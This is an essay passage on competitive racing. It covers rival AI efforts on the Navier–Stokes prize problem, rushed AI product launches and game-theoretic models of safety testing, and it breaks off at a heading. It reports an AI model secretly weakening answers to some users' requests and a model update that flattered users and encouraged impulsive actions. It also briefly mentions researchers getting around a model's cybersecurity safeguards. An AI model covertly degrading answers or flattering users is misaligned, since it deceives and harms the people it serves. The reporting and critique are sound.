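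## Does racing still cost quality when a computer checks the proof?

Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language, so a proof that passes can't contain a logical mistake, however quickly it was written. In September 2026, two groups rushed out Lean-checked results on a famous problem about fluids. Both had the mathematics right, but one apologized for the quality of its papers.

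### A year's head start

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in finite time. The official problem has four versions. Two require a proof that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. The other two require a flow that blows up, and the solver may apply a smooth outside force to the fluid. Mathematicians also study the Euler equations, which describe a simpler fluid without viscosity (internal friction).

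Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, found a promising way to make a fluid blow up. As Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, they start with a smooth flow and add a small, fine ripple that the flow will amplify, then a finer one, and so on forever. Each ripple needs a small push from outside, and it is hard to keep the sum of all the pushes smooth. The kth derivative of a push with size A and frequency F is about A × F^k, so A has to shrink faster than any power of F grows. By 2023 they had made a version of the Euler equations blow up, but only with a force too rough for the prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

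Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, spent about a year trying to make the force smooth, using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On August 15, 2026, they succeeded for the Euler equations, and by August 22 Lean had confirmed the proof. But the proof was almost unreadable, and Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster as calling the AI's first version "the most horrendous I have ever read". The pair spent the next two weeks rewriting it and wanted several more weeks.

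### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened next. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and they decided to try their newest internal model on all the open ones. They set groups of AI agents, which could run code and message one another, to work on all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and on some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents proved in roughly 50 hours that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, a stronger result than Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

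OpenAI then moved agents over from the other problems, gave them the Euler solution and shared the most useful ideas between groups. On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force. A second model took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, put the cost at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that all the text the agents wrote would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About 43 percent of that text concerned Navier–Stokes, so that part would cost about $6.5 million.

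Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers just before midnight on September 7, and OpenAI announced its proof the next morning. Neither strictly scooped the other, because they proved different theorems. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force, but the pair lost whatever chance they had of solving Navier–Stokes first.

### What each side says about the calls

On September 3, after hearing that rumours about his work with Alpöge had spread, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. He said they would post their results shortly and had decided against rushing out a Lean proof with an unpolished paper. On September 6 he had two calls with OpenAI, which Bubeck joined.

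Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers. In the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes proof a day later. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write the paper on the Navier–Stokes result and credit OpenAI's model with the solution. He says Bubeck twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck allegedly replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster turned down both offers.

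TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's reply. He says he first wrote to Alpöge to offer the pair "all the academic accolades" because he thought they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and only learned on the call that they hadn't. He says the remark about Alpöge concerned a plan for Buckmaster to lead a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof. Bubeck thought an Anthropic employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's work, but says he never asked to remove Alpöge's name from the pair's own work. He apologized for the career remark, and says he made and withdrew it after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press.

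The two men may be describing the same authorship proposal, since the second offer, as Buckmaster describes it, would also have left Alpöge off only the Navier–Stokes paper. The calls were private, so outsiders can't check either account.

The dispute over user data is more serious. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that the two sides' proofs differ significantly. It also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

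Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof relied on a smooth outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else who was trying that route. OpenAI's explanation is that it assigned every version of the problem to some group of agents. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were also public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the route without the pair's drafts. TNW argues that finding out whether they did would require the agents' logs and the data terms of the products the pair used.

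The date the rumour began is also in doubt. Peter Woit writes in *A Modest Proposal* that it first appeared on September 4, three days after OpenAI says it began. But Buckmaster was writing about the rumour on September 3, so it must have circulated earlier in private.

### The standard that survived

Buckmaster and Alpöge published three results on September 7, all of which Lean had checked. Buckmaster admitted that the Euler write-up "can only be described as AI slop". They held back a fourth result, on a modified version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which had neither a finished Lean check nor a presentable write-up. The unfinished check seems to have been the reason, since they had published the Euler proof despite its poor write-up. With a rival about to announce, they accepted poor writing but still waited for Lean to check a proof before publishing it.

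This is more direct evidence than the histories of cold fusion and BICEP2 that a race lowered quality. The pair had told OpenAI that they wanted more time, and when they published early, they said what was wrong with the papers and why. The AI model had made the proof unreadable in August, before anyone was hurrying, but the race took away the time to fix it.

Lean also leaves people to check that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians meant to prove. It could accept a proof that a fluid can blow up under an outside force, but that proof wouldn't show what happens without the force.

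### Writing, credit and understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration on September 11 against the way AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. They wrote that solutions are often "announced in a rush", which leaves no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Within a week, more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration (Proofs and Prompts, 2026, *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*). The medallists had hurried too, and Tao regretted that they had skipped a wider consultation because the matter seemed so urgent.

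The complaint about citation is only partly fair. The main text of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement doesn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, but the paper cites them. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says the proof follows a strategy closely related to theirs.

The complaint fits OpenAI's next release better. On October 6 the company posted 372 AI-generated results in 719 files. Huiberts (2026) says in *This is normal bad work* that the files credit ideas poorly, are very hard to follow and contain errors serious enough for a retraction. ChatGPT users had already found some of the results and were still writing them up when OpenAI scooped them. Huiberts is a harsh critic, and she doesn't count the errors, so we can't tell how many of the 372 results have them. She also thinks the files were a by-product of testing a model. If she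 is right, OpenAI was careless but wasn't racing anyone.

Before Lean, mathematicians who wanted credit for a proof had to explain it well enough to convince other experts, which gave them a reason to write clearly. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it. A Lean check weakens this reason to write clearly. In November, Alpöge and an internal AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), and Lean users confirmed that it was correct before anyone understood how it worked. In September, Buckmaster, then Alpöge's co-author, had told OpenAI that people should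 first see a result as a mathematical argument and not just as a formal certificate. Alpöge released only the certificate in November, though it isn't clear whether a rival influenced that decision.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Gowers (2026) argues in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that some mainly want to solve problems and others mainly want to understand, and that neither group is wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, one of the two respondents in *Proofs and Prompts*, expects people to work out what an AI proof means after it appears, as they have done with very long human proofs.

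Mathematicians can at least improve a rushed proof without starting again, because a correct proof stays correct while people rewrite it. A crystallographer who wants to improve a rushed structure usually needs new crystals. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that by November 20 Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The obstacle is finding someone to do the rewriting. Cohn calls it exceptionally unpleasant work, for which mathematicians give less credit than for the discovery.

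A race can also end other people's useful work. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska solved, and says he gained from losing because her solution opened up new research that he could join. He could hardly have gained as much from a proof he couldn't read. Tao, quoted in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, makes the related point that a famous problem produces new methods for as long as people are working on it, so much is lost when it is turned into a "viral social media post".

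The race had less effect on which version of the Navier–Stokes problem people solved. OpenAI's proof satisfied the official rules but left open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had chosen the version with a force long before they had a rival, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method led to that version. By November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge also had a Lean-checked proof for the version without a force, so the gap lasted about ten weeks.

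### When a rumour is enough

In *Researcher's Dilemma*, two researchers who know they have the same idea stop taking any time to improve it. OpenAI started without such an idea, after hearing that someone had solved a famous problem. It took the news as a sign that AI could solve the problem too, and had a proof four days later.

Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that mathematicians may stop telling one another about promising lines of research, now that a rumour can set off a massive AI effort. He says this would reverse "centuries of traditions of open science". Willison compares this to computer security, where hackers who hear that a program has an unfixed flaw can set AI agents to find it.

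Tao's warning is a prediction, but it fits the secrecy that Hong and Walsh found among biologists who feared being scooped. Secrecy could also give mathematicians back some time for careful writing, since Buckmaster and Alpöge were rewriting their proof without interruption until word got out. But other mathematicians would hear about new methods later.

### Three announcements

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and the executive withdrew the claim. The solutions were presumably correct, so checking them in Lean wouldn't have prevented the mistake. A literature search or an email to Bloom would have shown that they weren't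 new.

OpenAI was more careful in May 2026. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* reports that an OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points, among n points on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. This time, outside mathematicians checked the proof before OpenAI announced it. They could judge whether the result was new and whether the argument made sense, as well as whether it was right. Such checks need experts with time to spare, who are scarce. Scientific American reports that by June, journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

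Five months later OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. In 3-SAT, a computer looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. OpenAI announced the refutation on October 26 with a Lean proof. Anthropic also posted a refutation, and says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model had found the core algorithm on October 16. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

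In that case, rough exposition did little lasting harm. Researchers knew from the start that the result was true, so they could spend their time simplifying the argument instead of looking for a mistake. But they had an algorithm, which people can take apart and improve, so 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis are unlikely to become clear as quickly.

### Young mathematicians

Graduate students and postdocs have the most to lose from a missed result, because they still need jobs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, collected anonymous answers from 268 of them at almost 60 institutions. DeepTech reports that nearly 70 percent had become less inclined to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the pace of AI was draining their motivation. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked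 using it. Even so, over 60 percent paid for an AI subscription themselves, and about 17 percent spent $200 a month.

DeepTech attributes this spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. That sounds more like pressure to produce enough papers for the job market than fear of a particular rival. None of these figures measures how many people were scooped or published too early. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer.

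DeepTech does give one example of a mathematician who rushed. An Italian who had worked independently on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years released an unfinished manuscript around the time of Alpöge's announcement.

### What a mathematician will still wait for

Suppose a mathematician has a new proof, and each day a rival has a 10 percent chance of publishing the same result. If she waits 17 hours for a Lean check like OpenAI's, her risk of losing the race is 7 percent. If the check takes a week, about as long as Buckmaster and Alpöge's did, the risk is 52 percent. If she spends three weeks rewriting the proof for readers, it is 89 percent.

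A fast check is therefore worth the wait even in a close race, particularly if other mathematicians won't believe an AI-written proof without one. She also can't gamble on a mistake going unnoticed, as scientists could in the earlier example where only half of all errors were found. But she has a strong reason to put off the rewriting until after she publishes, and little reason to do it then, because she will already have the credit.

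Faster checking doesn't solve that problem, and may make it worse by letting people claim priority sooner. Changing what earns credit might help. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" centred on priority and publication records. They want departments to rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations when hiring, so that candidates have to show they understand the mathematics. Journals could also treat the first readable proof of a theorem as a discovery in its own right. A team beaten to a Lean certificate could then still earn credit by writing the proof up carefully, although rivals might race to publish the first readable version.

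## Do AI companies launch worse products to answer rivals?

AI companies also race to launch models and features before their rivals do, or soon afterwards. A scientist who publishes first usually keeps the credit, whereas a company can lose its customers if its product is bad. But a company can often fix a faulty product within days, so launching too soon may do it little harm.

The table lists six launches that went wrong in public, each with a recent move by a rival.

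| Launch | Recent move by a rival | Fault | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard demonstration, February 8, 2023 | Microsoft showed its Bing chatbot 1 day earlier | False claim in an advertisement | Continued work; Bard was not yet public |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT about 4 months earlier | Historically absurd pictures | Paused the feature after 3 weeks |
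| Google's AI Overviews, May 14, 2024 | OpenAI presented GPT-4o 1 day earlier | Absurd answers above search results | Kept the feature and promised improvements |
| GPT-4o update, April 24, 2025 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 days earlier | Flattery | Began withdrawing it after 4 days |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about 7 weeks earlier | Secretly weakened answers | Promised a change after 1 day |
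| Meta's Muse Image, July 7, 2026 | Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 7 days earlier | Pictures of people without their consent | Withdrew the feature after 3 days |

### Did a rival cause the haste?

The best evidence would be a company's admission that a rival made it hurry. Internal documents would be nearly as good, and staff testimony would be weaker but still useful. Launching soon after a rival proves little by itself, because some rival has often just launched something. If a company has four rivals, and each launches something notable at random times, once every two months on average, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one of them launched something in the past two weeks.

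Two companies can announce products a day apart without one answering the other. Google announced that it was releasing AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results, to everyone in the United States one day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o. Google made the announcement at its annual conference, whose date it had set well in advance, so it can't have been reacting to the previous day's news, though the conference itself may have been a deadline.

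The evidence is better for Bard, Google's first answer to ChatGPT. Google announced it on February 6, 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Microsoft demonstrated its own chatbot the next day, and Google gave a live presentation in Paris the day after that, according to gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement*. In one advertisement, Bard wrongly said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, when another telescope had done so years earlier.

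On an internal forum, Google employees called the Bard announcement "rushed" and "botched", and one wrote of "rushing Bard to market in a panic", according to Business Insider India's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023). The comments were jokes made after the event by people who were also angry about layoffs and may not have worked on Bard. Together with the dates, though, they make Bard the clearest of the six cases in which a rival hurried a company.

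Anthropic admitted that it acted hastily with Claude Fable 5, but it didn't mention a rival. The company had programmed the model to give weaker answers, without telling users, to some requests about building advanced AI. It disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and one critic called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

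Anthropic then explained that it had hidden the limits because users can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to build. Hidden safeguards allowed the company "to ship quickly with very few false positives", according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now go openly to an older model.

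This is a direct admission that Anthropic accepted a worse product to save time, but we don't know why it was in a hurry. It had filed confidentially to go public just over a week earlier, which could also have been a reason to launch soon. It wasn't struggling to catch up, either. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, found Fable 5 better than nearly every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin". But competition may have influenced the hidden limits, which applied to people doing the kind of work that rival developers do.

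The evidence about Muse Image is weaker. In the week of its launch, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described Meta as one of several companies "aggressively trying to catch up" with the leaders. That is a reporter's view of Meta's general position and doesn't show whether Meta launched Muse Image earlier than planned.

OpenAI's long account of the GPT-4o update doesn't mention a rival either. Companies have good reasons to leave rivals out of a public apology, so the omission doesn't rule out competition. The timing of Gemini's image generator is also weak evidence, because OpenAI had made its move about four months earlier.

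### Would more time have helped?

Google could have checked Bard's false claim about a telescope in minutes, without postponing the presentation, so haste can at most explain why nobody checked it.

GPT-4o's flattery was harder to catch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had changed how it trained the model, partly by rewarding answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the thumbs-up reward and other changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. As well as praising users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

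OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests required before launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on their impressions alone, and chose to launch it.

Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same favourable results. OpenAI needed a test for flattery, or a rule that let testers' doubts stop a launch, and it promised both afterwards. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, which would take extra time. The company may have neglected these things because it was in a hurry, or just as easily because it trusted its test results too much.

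Google introduced errors into Gemini's pictures of people while trying to correct the faults of older image generators. Those generators had made violent or sexually explicit images of real people, and Google tuned Gemini to avoid this, partly by making its pictures more diverse. Gemini then produced images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google senior vice president admitted that the feature had "missed the mark". Michigan Public (2024) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "improved launch processes" and more rigorous testing. This amounts to admitting that the checks were inadequate, but not that a rival was the reason.

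A lack of time was probably not the main problem with Muse Image. Meta let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in an AI-generated picture. Meta included people unless they opted out and didn't notify them when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Actors, their union and a talent agency protested. Meta told Reuters it had meant to offer "a useful creative tool", Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

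Meta could have asked for consent first, but far fewer people would then have been available for the pictures. Competition might make a company choose the more popular and less considerate design even if it had another year to test and decide.

### Launches that don't fit the pattern

All six launches were included because they went wrong, so, as with the famous mistakes in physics, we can't use them to estimate how often haste causes faults. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but people remember the one it withdrew. Other launches make the link between competition and faults look weaker.

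Competition sometimes leads companies to delay a product, even when a rival is ahead. In March 2026, Meta reportedly postponed a new model because it did worse than models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Hiring Spree Doesn’t Seem to Be Going So Great*. Customers can compare two models side by side, so a company gains little by rushing out one that is plainly worse. This resembles the contests in which the prize goes to the best entry rather than the earliest.

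Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro slipped from its promised June 2026 launch to July, even though OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because the model could carry out cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI in annualized revenue and was insisting that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after news of the delay. Later that month, it scrapped another model, which was due in October, because of safety concerns, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

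Faults also appear when no rival's launch seems to explain them. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Anthropic's Claude had got worse. Anthropic later traced the complaints to a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that cleared the model's memory in old sessions, and an added instruction to write less, which hurt its coding. Fortune (2026) reports that many users suspected Anthropic of rationing scarce computing power. Such a shortage may come from having too many customers, which would not suggest that Anthropic was losing to a rival.

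OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 (Roytburg, 2025). Users disliked the new model's colder manner, so OpenAI brought back GPT-4o. Four months earlier, it had withdrawn an update for being too warm. OpenAI seems to have had trouble judging how people wanted the product to behave, whether or not it was rushing.

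Some companies may hurry out of habit. Stan (2026) argues in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that for two years large technology companies reflexively put generative AI into every product and launched it fast. One Google Earth feature lasted a day. General competition over AI could have created this habit even if no company was responding to a particular launch, much as scientists hurry when they only fear they have a rival.

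### A rushed launch that mostly worked

The best documentary evidence of competitive pressure concerns OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.2, which went fairly well. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. About two weeks later, on December 1, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and moved resources to ChatGPT from other projects, including advertising, according to Fortune (2025), citing The Information. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

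Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that GPT-5.2 was a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Simo may well be right, because ten days is far too short to develop a new model from scratch, but it is long enough to bring a launch date forward. Fortune (2025) nevertheless calls the release the first part of OpenAI's counterattack and says it put the company back on top of many benchmarks. Five days later, OpenAI released an image generator to compete with Google's.

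Altman later conceded that OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing. The company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and similar abilities, and he said it had "limited bandwidth", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI*. Pressure from rivals may have affected which qualities OpenAI worked on, because developers can easily compare scores in mathematics and coding, while good prose is harder to score and easier to neglect. But Altman defended the priorities as a good choice, and OpenAI might have made the same choice without a rival.

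A delay can also end well. In 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.6, and the company made what Altman called "many changes" before releasing it in July. Early users praised it as more reliable than Fable 5 for regular tasks. But they were comparing it with a rival's model, not the version OpenAI would have launched without the delay, so their praise doesn't show how much the delay helped.

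### Why it can make sense to launch first and repair later

A software company can often undo a bad release by restoring the previous version, an option that a crystallographer with poor crystals doesn't have. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users on a Friday. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

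Suppose a company can launch today or spend T more days on tests, and each day of delay costs it v in lost business. The product has a serious fault with probability p, and the tests would catch it with probability c. If the fault reaches customers, it costs the company d for each of the R days until the repair, plus lasting damage of L. The company should wait if

p × c × (d × R + L) > v × T.

The table uses invented figures. Two weeks of tests cost $14 million in lost business, the chance of a serious fault is 20 percent, and a fault costs $5 million a day.

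| Repair time | Lasting damage | Chance that tests catch the fault | Expected benefit of testing | Better choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | None | 100% | $4 million | Launch |
| 21 days | None | 100% | $21 million | Test |
| 4 days | $100 million | 100% | $24 million | Test |
| 4 days | $100 million | 50% | $12 million | Launch |

In the first row, a company that launches early expects to lose $4 million to faults and gain $14 million in business, so it isn't being careless with its own money. The last row is closer to the GPT-4o update, since tests that don't measure flattery are unlikely to catch it however long they run.

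Public use can also uncover faults that a company wouldn't have thought to test for. OpenAI makes this argument about subtle changes in tone. Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that its safeguards would block some harmless requests, according to Dianne Na Penn, a product leader there. She said the company was working on improvements "post-launch" because it wanted to make the model available as soon as it safely could.

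A company can reduce the risk by releasing a product to a few users first, but only if it measures the right thing. OpenAI did this with a bad update to GPT-4o, and the users' approval made the company more confident in it.

Google kept AI Overviews running despite ridicule over answers such as one recommending glue on pizza. In *AI Overviews*, Google says that people who used the feature were more satisfied with their searches and that many of the embarrassing screenshots were fake. Google also found content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview, according to Search Engine Roundtable. That figure leaves out false answers that broke no policy, so it doesn't settle whether Google launched too early. But a company that believed errors were rare and easy to correct had little reason to withdraw the whole feature.

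### When repair comes too late

When a company doesn't pay for all the damage a fault causes, it may launch even though society would be better off if it waited. Suppose that in the first row of the table, a fault would also do $60 million of harm to people who can't make the company pay. Testing would then be worth $16 million to society and cost $14 million, so the company should wait. But it would still launch, because it counts only the $4 million benefit to itself.

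People who withdrew their consent could not remove pictures that others had already made of them with Meta's Muse Image, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). Meta could turn off the feature in three days, but that did not remove copies already in circulation. OpenAI likewise could not undo any impulsive decisions people had made with GPT-4o's encouragement.

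Some products can't be withdrawn. In 2025, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) it planned to let anyone download. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," the company said, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. A cyberattack carried out with Astra would also have been hard to reverse. These two delays are what the formula predicts for a company that expects lasting damage. But they are only two cases, and a company whose model isn't ready for other reasons may prefer to say it is being careful.

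Even a quick technical fix may leave customers unhappy. Some Claude users said they had cancelled their subscriptions before Anthropic admitted its performance problems in April 2026. After the hidden limits in Fable 5 were discovered, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the company "anti-science". Making the limits visible may not have restored his trust.

A company may also lose control over when its product returns. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government restricted foreign access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned the model off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company still built a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the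 time, and it restored the model on July 1, after 19 days. The new safeguard also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

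## Do AI developers cut safety testing when they race?

Before releasing a powerful model, leading AI developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it would deceive the people using it. A developer can launch sooner by skipping some of these tests. The temptation to skip them is greater than with tests for ordinary faults, because most of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never used it.

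### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3 beats one with capability 0.8 and safety 0.7. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

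In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity has much the same role as the priority premium in science.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

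s = µ / (e × n),

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. If µ is at least e × n, the teams take every precaution. The table shows the risk when e is 1, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for three levels of knowledge.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
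| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A higher µ makes the race safer because capability then matters more relative to cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes it safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability.

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public and e is 1, the leading team can set its safety level only as high as its lead, so a leader that is 0.1 ahead has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster.

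In all three cases, the teams take extra risk, but the most capable one still wins, as it would if they all took full precautions.

### When a shared danger slows the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

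Suppose that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, that racing together raises each firm's profits by 10 percent a year, and that the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Slowing to the pace of safety research halves that growth, so both firms are better off slowing down once the risk exceeds 5 percent a year.

The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't respond to one another. Here, a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to speed up too. Secrecy also has the opposite effect, making restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a large lead before its rival reacts.

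Openness doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop developing but can't start again. When firms find out slowly that a rival has stopped, both may continue until there is a disaster. But finding out somewhat faster can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three developers. They take AI from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When all three are under the same limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance is 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, and adjusted the strength of competition until the developers chose that speed. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how much real competition speeds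 developers up.

These newer models are mainly about speed. Firms in them don't choose how thoroughly to test, so the 2013 model is more relevant to this question.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants in a simple race repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more right away but added to a private risk. The researchers conclude that fear of falling behind encouraged unsafe choices. But they varied only the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent), not the competition, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have behaved without a rival.

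### How long testers get

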